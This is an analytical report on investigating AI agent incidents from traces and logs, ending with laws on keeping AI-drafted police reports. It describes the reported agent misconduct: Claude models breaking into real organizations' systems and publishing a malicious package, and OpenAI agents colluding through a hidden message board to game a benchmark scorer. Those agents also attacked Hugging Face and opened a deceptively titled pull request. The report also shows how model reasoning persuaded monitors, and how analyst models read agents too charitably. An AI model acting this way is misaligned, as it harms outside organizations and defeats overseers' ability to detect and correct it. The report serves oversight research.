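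When physicians had both the summary and the record, they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions. Their accuracy was 86.7%, against 88.1% with the record alone, and neither that difference nor the small saving in time was statistically significant. They relied on the summary alone for about 83% of questions on past heart procedures, but for only 28% of those on whether a patient had a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. If the hospital had given them only the summary, they would have had no record to consult for the remaining questions.

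Participants in the Magentic-UI research similarly wanted an overview with a way to see the details. In the second study, they ranked the full display last for general preference, but the eight asked about checking ranked it first for that purpose.

The contents of the overview also matter. Participants particularly liked the lists of assumptions, and in the exam experiment people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against an answer. For the deleted records, a green tick beside "only records older than 90 days" would repeat the agent's error. A note saying "Assumed that all dates are written year first, after looking at five records" would give the approver a reason to open the list of deletions.

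Some researchers think checking finished work is the wrong approach. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), which tested a step-by-step spreadsheet agent with 16 people, argues that oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, stress that people must be able to step in before small divergences become serious failures. Asking about date formats before the deletion would certainly have been better than searching for 37 records afterwards. But a person who approves each step still depends on the agent's description of it, and if a customer complains on day 45, someone still has to look up what happened.

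## Anthropic's 2026 incident reports and the traces behind them

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organizations' computer systems during security tests. It explained that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, since they described it that way in their reasoning. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It had kept the traces of the runs and used them to test whether the models' stated beliefs explained their actions.

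### The July explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, says the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

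Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated organization's system, and stopped when it recognized that the system was real.

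Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then argued itself back into thinking that this was a simulation.

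Even in July, the explanation did not fit Opus 4.7, whose reasoning identified the company as real in all four runs. Anthropic mentioned this but still gave the false belief as its main explanation. It also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted. It wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it wanted more testing before drawing that conclusion.

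How to prevent a repeat depends on why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would get around the filter. Likewise, if Claude had only been misinformed about the network, sealing the network would fix most of the problem, but a model that explains away inconvenient evidence could do so in other settings too.

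Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, named the operational failure and two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic published the full retraction on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

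### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. Neither of the two organizations it reached before publishing had noticed the intrusion, so without the traces they might never have learned of it.

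This search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling traces for METR to review. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic found this run about seven months after it took place, and by then a company that deleted traces after 30 days would no longer have had the record.

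Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million traces, including logs from training and from helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million traces, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four incidents again, which is a good sign, but four is a small sample. A search that misses 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also already knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the search.

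The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly implies that the company needed the larger search to find the incidents. Its better point is that a legal duty to report an incident starts when a company knows about it, and few developers could afford to look this hard. Before July, even Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation traces, after the runs had ended.

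### Comparing the reasoning with the evidence

To test Mythos 5's account, researchers showed the tool outputs from its run, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. Anthropic reports that the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as such, treated 72% as part of a simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

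Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. The original model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and a person told the same thing would also lean towards thinking they were in a simulation. The copies had not seen that prompt. They were also answering a direct question, whereas the original model was busy with a task. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

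The percentages also depend on language models that graded the text. Anthropic's researchers designed these graders and read the flagged passages, but there were too many judgments to check all of them by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons of one grader's results under different conditions more than any single rate. This reasoning supports the replays described below better than it supports the contrast between 79% and 1%, because those two figures come from different procedures.

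Researchers also paused the trace at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250, that share had fallen to around 15%. It fell to almost zero after the first compaction of the model's context and jumped to about 40% after the second.

The answer an overseer got would therefore have depended on when they interrupted the run to ask this question. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise).

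### Replaying edited traces

Researchers can estimate what a model would have done if one fact had been different. They give it the trace up to a chosen action, change a line, and let it continue from there many times. If the change doesn't affect what the model does, the information in that line probably wasn't influencing its behaviour.

Anthropic ran such replays for the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

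| Model | Change to the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
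| Research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | Inserted a thought that the internet was real | Stopped every time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the real site in 23% of replays instead of 69%, mostly by only reading from it |

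The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the added signs raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs. If its belief in a simulation had allowed it to go ahead, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

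But evidence about whether the internet was real did affect Mythos 5's behavior, because a single unambiguous line kept it off its original route. It seems to have needed near-certainty to stop, and during the incident it never ran systematic tests that might have provided this. Anthropic calls the fault biased reasoning. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, although the model's answers under questioning contradicted each other.

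When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of answers. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. A general statement that the models thought they were in a simulation would have hidden this problem with authorization.

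The research model's result weakens the hopeful part of the July report. The model did recognize a real company and stop, but it rarely did so again when researchers replayed the trace from that point. The original stop may have been luck, or the model might have stopped later in many of the replays if they had run longer than ten actions. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

A trace records what a model did in one run, so learning how often it would do the same takes more runs. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's separate tests.

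Replays also have weaknesses. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the tool outputs, which may not have resembled the real systems' outputs. Each replay also begins with the model's earlier misconduct in its context, which may be part of why a model continues it. The results for the scope reminders suggest that this effect is strong, since only three turns of the model's own activity more than halved the reminders' success.

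The new reading led Anthropic to examine how it had trained Mythos 5, which it would not have needed to do if the problem had been network settings. It found no single root cause. But it had left out some training exercises, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

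### Translating the model's internal activity

A model may process information that it never writes down, so Anthropic also looked for differences between Mythos 5's text and its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder takes the activations at one point in the text and produces an English paragraph to explain them. In one place where Mythos 5 wrote about the "simulated internet", the autoencoder's paragraph described the network as real.

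Anthropic examined 234 actions in which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's output contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised the possibility.

These paragraphs are also renderings, and they can be wrong. Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can confabulate, meaning they can produce a plausible explanation that the activations do not support. A reviewer can check a summary of a chain of thought by reading the full chain of thought. Nobody can read activations that way, so researchers have to check the paragraphs indirectly.

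One check used a second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a particular word. Where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, this tool detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. The difference is consistent with the autoencoder's output, but small.

Researchers also tested whether the explanations were consistent by generating five sets for each of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They counted an answer only if at least three of the five sets repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalizing, and 103 answers (4%) met this standard. Even these answers may not show rationalizing, because when a model is writing out an argument for carrying on, an explanation such as "building a justification for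 continuing" may just describe the text. Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive on its own.

### A monitor that the reasoning persuaded

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitoring would have caught the incidents. One of its systems reviews agents' traces after the fact, using Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions and then a second filter. Given the complete Mythos 5 trace, it flagged only around 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and tool outputs, it flagged about 50%. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. Anthropic's staff had reached much the same conclusion in July after reading the same reasoning.

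Anthropic found that the monitor would have flagged the research model's run when given the model's reasoning, but probably only because the model had written there about the harm it was causing. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions and outputs alone didn't make the harm clear.

A company could run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person examine any run that either pass flags. That would have caught both of these incidents, though it would cost more and probably raise more false alarms. The results are a good reason to add a second pass, but not to stop reading the models' reasoning, because the evidence comes from a handful of runs and access to the chain of thought nearly always helped in OpenAI's much larger monitoring experiments.

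The wider search for incidents had a similar weakness, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million traces that the first scan picked out. The search found the Mythos 5 run again, but a reviewer that can be persuaded could still have missed another run in which the model argued its case well.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's customers normally see only summaries, but in July the company promised to release a lightly redacted trace of the Mythos 5 incident, and it has since done so. It withheld the traces of the other incidents to protect the organizations affected.

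The published trace lets readers see what came before and after the passages that Anthropic quotes. At action 81, for example, Mythos 5 noted that the protection against automated sign-ups on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. Readers can judge whether it had any good reason to change its mind.

They can also redo parts of the analysis. Other people or models could sort the tool outputs into real and simulated, which would test Anthropic's graders. Researchers at other companies could try their own monitors on the trace, with and without the reasoning. Anthropic says that the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in its reasoning in three cases, or 1% of all actions. But its timeline of the run goes up to action 1,881, and three out of 1,881 is less than 0.2%. The percentage presumably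 refers to a smaller set of actions, and someone with the trace could try to work out which by counting.

Outsiders can't check some of the other claims. They can't repeat the replays without access to Mythos 5, or the autoencoder tests without its activations. The trace also can't show whether the search of 481 million others missed anything, and readers have to trust that Anthropic's redactions removed nothing important.

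METR could check more because its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to traces, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In July, METR had proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026. Its list of updates included no report on these incidents, although the list doesn't cover all of its work.

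Even when METR publishes, readers may not see the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study on another subject. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe them in general terms. The four incidents involved seven runs, and so far the public can read the trace of one run.

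## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers got the raw chains of thought of about 1,300 agents, which OpenAI's customers can't get. The traces were too long for them to read in the time they had, so they learned most of what the traces contained from reports by an AI model that had itself taken part in the events.

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had an impossible task because the specified vulnerability did not lead to the hidden data. About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and they used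 these messages to look for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model was the main driver of the intrusion and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. The outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt are unusually frank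 about how they worked and what went wrong.

### Six days on site

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. Besides the traces, they had a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up over 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

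Most of the traces were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person working full-time would need more than thirty years to read all 1,300.

Sol agents therefore did most of the reading. They often directed large groups of helper agents, searched the traces for patterns, and picked out a few passages for the investigators to inspect. The investigators also read many board messages themselves, along with selected parts of many traces, a few of them chosen at random.

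### Finding out what was missing

The investigators began their first visit with about 80 traces that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI soon added about 200 more. It had found these traces by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators could read any of them, but they didn't know what share of the relevant activity the set covered.

The outside investigators found that the agents' traces were incomplete by comparing them with the message board. On their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the analyst identified the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and concluded that the traces covered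 roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them with a simple search for the name of the board's location. This time the analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the week they studied.

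The larger set also let the investigators correct a basic misreading. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and they had taken it for a phase of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. With only the smaller set, they might have described a joint project and missed the agent assigning the work.

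Even the larger set had gaps. The agents worked in sealed-off environments called containers, which sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased recent activity from its trace, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent commented in its reasoning on messages it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of the traces also broke off early.

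The traces gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators collected known times from places where an agent happened to see the time, such as a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times also tend to cluster, which made the test easier than the real problem. An error of even a few minutes could reverse the order of two messages and make an agent that copied an idea look like its source.

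Some evidence was lost before the investigators arrived. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and their heavy traffic caused an outage on July 4. While dealing with the security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, and it said this erased every message on that board. The investigators saw only one trace from before the switch and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Replacing a compromised system was sensible, but keeping a copy of the old one would have preserved the messages.

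OpenAI copied the later board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators found no sign that an agent had managed to delete or edit messages and thought it unlikely, but they could not rule it out. At least 7% of the traces contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small tests, so even entries recorded by the surrounding software need protection from the agent.

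### Errors by the AI analysts

Some of the analysts' errors were simple data mistakes. One analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another compared two sets of traces and reported differences that did not exist. A third was asked to search for anything interesting. It found real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims failed when someone checked them.

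False alarms were easier to handle than omissions. When Sol searched every trace for agents that had considered alerting people to the misconduct, it returned ten cases, three to six of which were real. A person can read ten passages and discard the wrong ones. But the important finding was that no agent had tried to alert anyone, and this depends on the search having missed nothing. Checking that by hand would mean reading the traces that Sol had passed over.

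The analysts' reports were also hard to check. They came to well over a thousand pages, were often difficult to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The passages they quoted made little sense without a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had to rely on the analysts' judgment "to a substantial extent in practice".

The investigators also did much of their writing after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer consult the traces. Their report describes an agent that other agents had pressed to join a risky experiment, which would probably have ruined that agent's chance of completing its task. The analyst's notes quote reasoning in which the agent decides to go ahead, but they don't make clear whether it did. Elsewhere, the investigators print a line of reasoning and admit that they lost track of which agent wrote it. A link from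 each quotation to its place in a trace would have settled both questions, but only for someone who could still open the trace.

Better instructions reduced some of these problems, but the investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also thought people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Both points seem right. Without AI, investigators would have had to examine a small sample of the traces, and in this case a sample chosen by searching for signs of intrusion had already proved misleading.

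### A misleadingly described code submission

The most troubling error concerned a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. One of the agents used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository. It titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of new code, so a maintainer who glanced at the list would have seen what looked like routine maintenance.

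A Sol analyst read the trace and wrote up the episode. The investigators judged its account "substantially misleading" because it did not clearly state that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They then asked another analyst to review the same behaviour. It answered that the first analyst might have *overstated* the problem, reasoning that the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as the agent knew, might also have had the repository owner's approval.

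Neither argument is sound. Approval from the board meant only that other agents had agreed, and those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code. An agent using stolen credentials also has little reason to think the owner has approved. The description would have been false even if the agent had real permission to change the code.

The analysts misframed the events by describing them from the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading, and they treated the board as an authority because that agent had done so. The investigators did not see either analyst state an outright falsehood. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted an agent's point of view in this way. They worried that its summaries described agents' reasoning too charitably and might also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

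The second review would have further misled anyone who could not see the source. The first analyst had played the episode down, and the second said that even this account overstated it, so a reader would probably have concluded that the episode was harmless. The investigators could compare both accounts with the pull request's title and text, and their report lists the episode among the strongest known examples of agents trying to mislead people.

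A charitable reading can also be correct. In another trace, an agent considered a method that would be "less suspicious". One analyst argued that the word referred to software that rejects malicious-looking content rather than to a person who might notice. That is plausible, since agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks. The report includes the example with the analyst's objection in a footnote, but readers would need the surrounding trace to decide whether the analyst was right.

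### An analyst model that had taken part

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 122 of the 1,196 traces from the third visit were from Sol agents. The investigators were therefore using Sol to review misconduct by other copies of Sol and by the research model those copies had worked with.

Two copies of a model have had the same training and are likely to make the same kinds of mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. A check interpreter who had learned the language from the official interpreter would have a similar problem. For example, in the reviews of the pull request, the second analyst repeated the first one's error in a stronger form.

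The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected one. Sol agents had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity that they knew to be unwanted, and reading hundreds of examples of such cooperation might make an analyst more inclined to cover for the agents it is reviewing.

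Most of the known errors look more like carelessness than collusion. Leaving data out of a chart or inventing differences between datasets doesn't obviously help the agents under review. The treatment of the pull request did help them, but a simpler explanation is that any model that reads an agent's justification at length may come to accept it, whether or not the two are copies. Mythos 5's reasoning also persuaded Anthropic's monitor, which ran on a different Claude model.

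To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the pull request trace to several models, with and without the agent's reasoning, and see which called the description deceptive. If only Sol excused it, shared identity would be the likely cause. If every model excused it when shown the reasoning, the reasoning would probably be the cause. Only models from the GPT-5.6 line appear in the published methods. OpenAI would be reluctant to send raw reasoning to a competitor's servers, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

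### Thirty passages in the original words

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others.

The investigators marked every paraphrase with curly brackets and put angle brackets around any part whose original meaning they were unsure of. One example begins `{I'll tell the board that I <solved this problem>`, meaning that the agent was going to report something and that "solved this problem" is a guess. In a few places the angle brackets contain only the word "unknown". Square brackets replace details that OpenAI wanted removed, such as the size of an agent's budget. The investigators also left out one passage because they were so unsure of its meaning that even a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision".

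The paraphrases are marked, so a reader knows which sentences are second-hand and which of those are doubtful. Commercial reasoning summaries and court transcripts rarely give any such warning.

However, the brackets can't show whether a confident paraphrase is right, and the paraphrases differ in tone from the original words. One agent that came across a security breach wrote, "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." In a paraphrase, another agent considers the same question: "Maybe I should report these exposed credentials? That's not my task". The paraphrase reads like a calm decision by someone who has thought about their duties, unlike the first agent's raw words, which read like hurried notes.

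The agents also tend to call themselves "we" in the verbatim passages, even when a single agent is deciding what to do, but mostly "I" in the paraphrases. The paraphrased passages may have used "I" originally, or the paraphrasing may have changed the pronoun, and only someone with the originals can check. The difference could matter because the investigation looked at whether the agents reasoned as individuals or as a group.

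OpenAI's own report is even less help on this point. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the two reports, criticizes OpenAI's for containing "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". For most readers, the thirty passages and the marked paraphrases are therefore the best available evidence of what the agents wrote.

### Scope and redactions

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the traces date from July 7 or later. The investigators could not examine the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training, which began in May, or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. Axios reports that this intrusion eventually gave the agents administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

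The two sides also agreed on seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the last, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat.

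Critics thought the team too small and the scope far too narrow. Some objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except for a general description of the terms. They also objected because the investigators would need OpenAI's goodwill to gain access after a future incident. They wanted something closer to an air-crash investigation, in which the company has no control over the findings. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when its first datasets proved inadequate.

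Wijk and colleagues largely concede the point about goodwill. They say that, as with METR's earlier risk report, the need for good relations with companies affected their judgments about drafting, editing and redactions, and that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders. They nevertheless "stand by" their substantive claims. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from removals noted in the text. They also praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted traces while its own investigation was still under way.

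The redaction statement is useful, but readers have to take it on trust. For example, the investigators first calculated that agents lost 7.5% of their running time to resets after finding the board. They believe this overstates the activity lost, and published an estimate of 3% to 4%. OpenAI had the reasons for the lower figure removed, so nobody outside can judge whether the adjustment was fair. The difference is small and probably changes none of the main findings, but readers would have to take a larger adjustment on trust too.

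OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the authors changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. Such changes are common when the subject of a report sees a draft, and some may have corrected mistakes, but readers can't detect them as easily as a missing number. The final version still contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI, including the finding that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in.

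The investigation did not check OpenAI's account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did not see the report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

### The access an investigation needs

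On July 28, the day before the two sides reached their agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the kinds of access METR asked for, some of which the investigators at OpenAI got.

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
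| Complete traces, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete traces of board users for July 7–13, with the gaps described above |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Tests that remove parts of the training data, for an even deeper investigation | None |

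METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the six-day investigation was worthwhile because it established how many agents took part, how they communicated, and that many had recognized the attack as outside their task.

The agents' motives are less certain. An analyst tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its source code. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully. Even if the tags are accurate, they describe the agents' written reasoning, which may not explain their actions, as Anthropic found with its own models.

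Anthropic could replay edited traces, but the outside investigators could not do the same with the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution for a model that had broken into another company's systems. But if OpenAI still holds the encrypted copy and the key, it could restore the model in a sealed environment for a limited set of replays. Investigators could then edit out the agents' expectation of finding clues about the scorer and see whether they still joined the attack.

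## Laws that require drafts or logs to be kept

OpenAI decided which records of the Hugging Face attack to keep and which to show the outside investigators. Two recent laws limit that freedom for other users and makers of AI. California requires police to keep the first draft of any report that AI helped to write, and the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events as they run. But people could keep everything either law requires and still lose the original words.

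### How AI drafts a police report

Draft One is a tool from Axon, a company that supplies body cameras to police. It sends the audio, but not the video, from an officer's camera to a variant of ChatGPT, which writes a narrative based on what people said. The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer can add observations, but the officer can delete them without filling them in. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the police report.

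In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and that nothing recorded which words came from the AI. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and lawyers.

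Axon's logs recorded little more than whether an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their AI-drafted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon, however, tracked internally which reports used the tool, and it exported the data for a Colorado police department that was struggling to find them.

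Axon defended not keeping drafts in a statement to Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*), saying it designed Draft One to mirror the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report. EFF replies that Draft One adds a second author, which a word processor does not.

EFF's reply is persuasive because a lawyer can question the officer but not the model. In EFF's example, a person says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show they are listening. If the report describes this as agreement, a court may need to know whether the officer remembers the person agreeing or just left the AI's sentence in place.

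### What California requires

California's SB 524 became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored it, and the association's director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that "due process requires transparency". The law covers tools that draft reports from body-camera or car-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, sets out four main duties:

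- Police agencies must have a policy that requires each report to name every AI program used and to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The policy must also require the officer who prepared the report to sign it, verifying that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. A first draft is the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
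- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report, if any.

The law requires the agency to keep the draft for as long as it keeps the report, with no set number of years. This helps reviewers, because the agency can't lawfully delete the draft while the report is still in use. The disclosure also helps, because a defence lawyer who reads it knows there is a draft to ask for. Draft One, as it worked in July 2025, could not have complied with the law.

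The law is weaker on enforcement because it sets no penalty for an agency that loses a draft. The state Assembly also narrowed the audit trail before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), a Senate analysis of the bill.

### A refusal missing from the report

Suppose an officer stops a driver and asks to look in the trunk. The driver answers, "I'd rather you didn't." The officer opens it anyway and finds a handgun. The signed report reads, "I asked to look in the trunk, where I located a handgun." The refusal could decide whether the search was lawful, but a judge who reads only the report won't learn of it.

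Whether the first draft would help depends on how the refusal went missing.

| What happened | Refusal in the first draft? | Refusal in the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI included the refusal and the officer deleted it | Yes | Yes |
| The AI left it out | No | Yes |
| The AI left it out, the officer requested a second draft that included it, and the officer deleted it | No | Yes |
| The driver shook their head without speaking | No | On the video only |

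In the first case, SB 524 does what its supporters wanted. Anyone who compares the two texts can see that the officer removed the refusal and ask why. If an officer instead added a false claim that the driver had consented and later blamed the AI, the draft would show that the AI hadn't written it.

In the second case, the draft could make matters worse, because it matches the report and a hurried reviewer might take the match as confirmation that the report is accurate. The draft is only an earlier account of the encounter, so it can't show what the AI left out. The third case is possible because the law requires agencies to keep only the first draft, even if the officer worked from a later one.

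The recording would show the refusal in all four cases. SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the recording but doesn't require the agency to keep the recording for as long as the report. If the agency's other rules allow it to delete recordings sooner, a defence lawyer could follow the audit trail to a recording that no longer exists. Requiring agencies to keep the recording, or at least its audio, for as long as the draft would solve most of this problem.

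### What the EU AI Act requires

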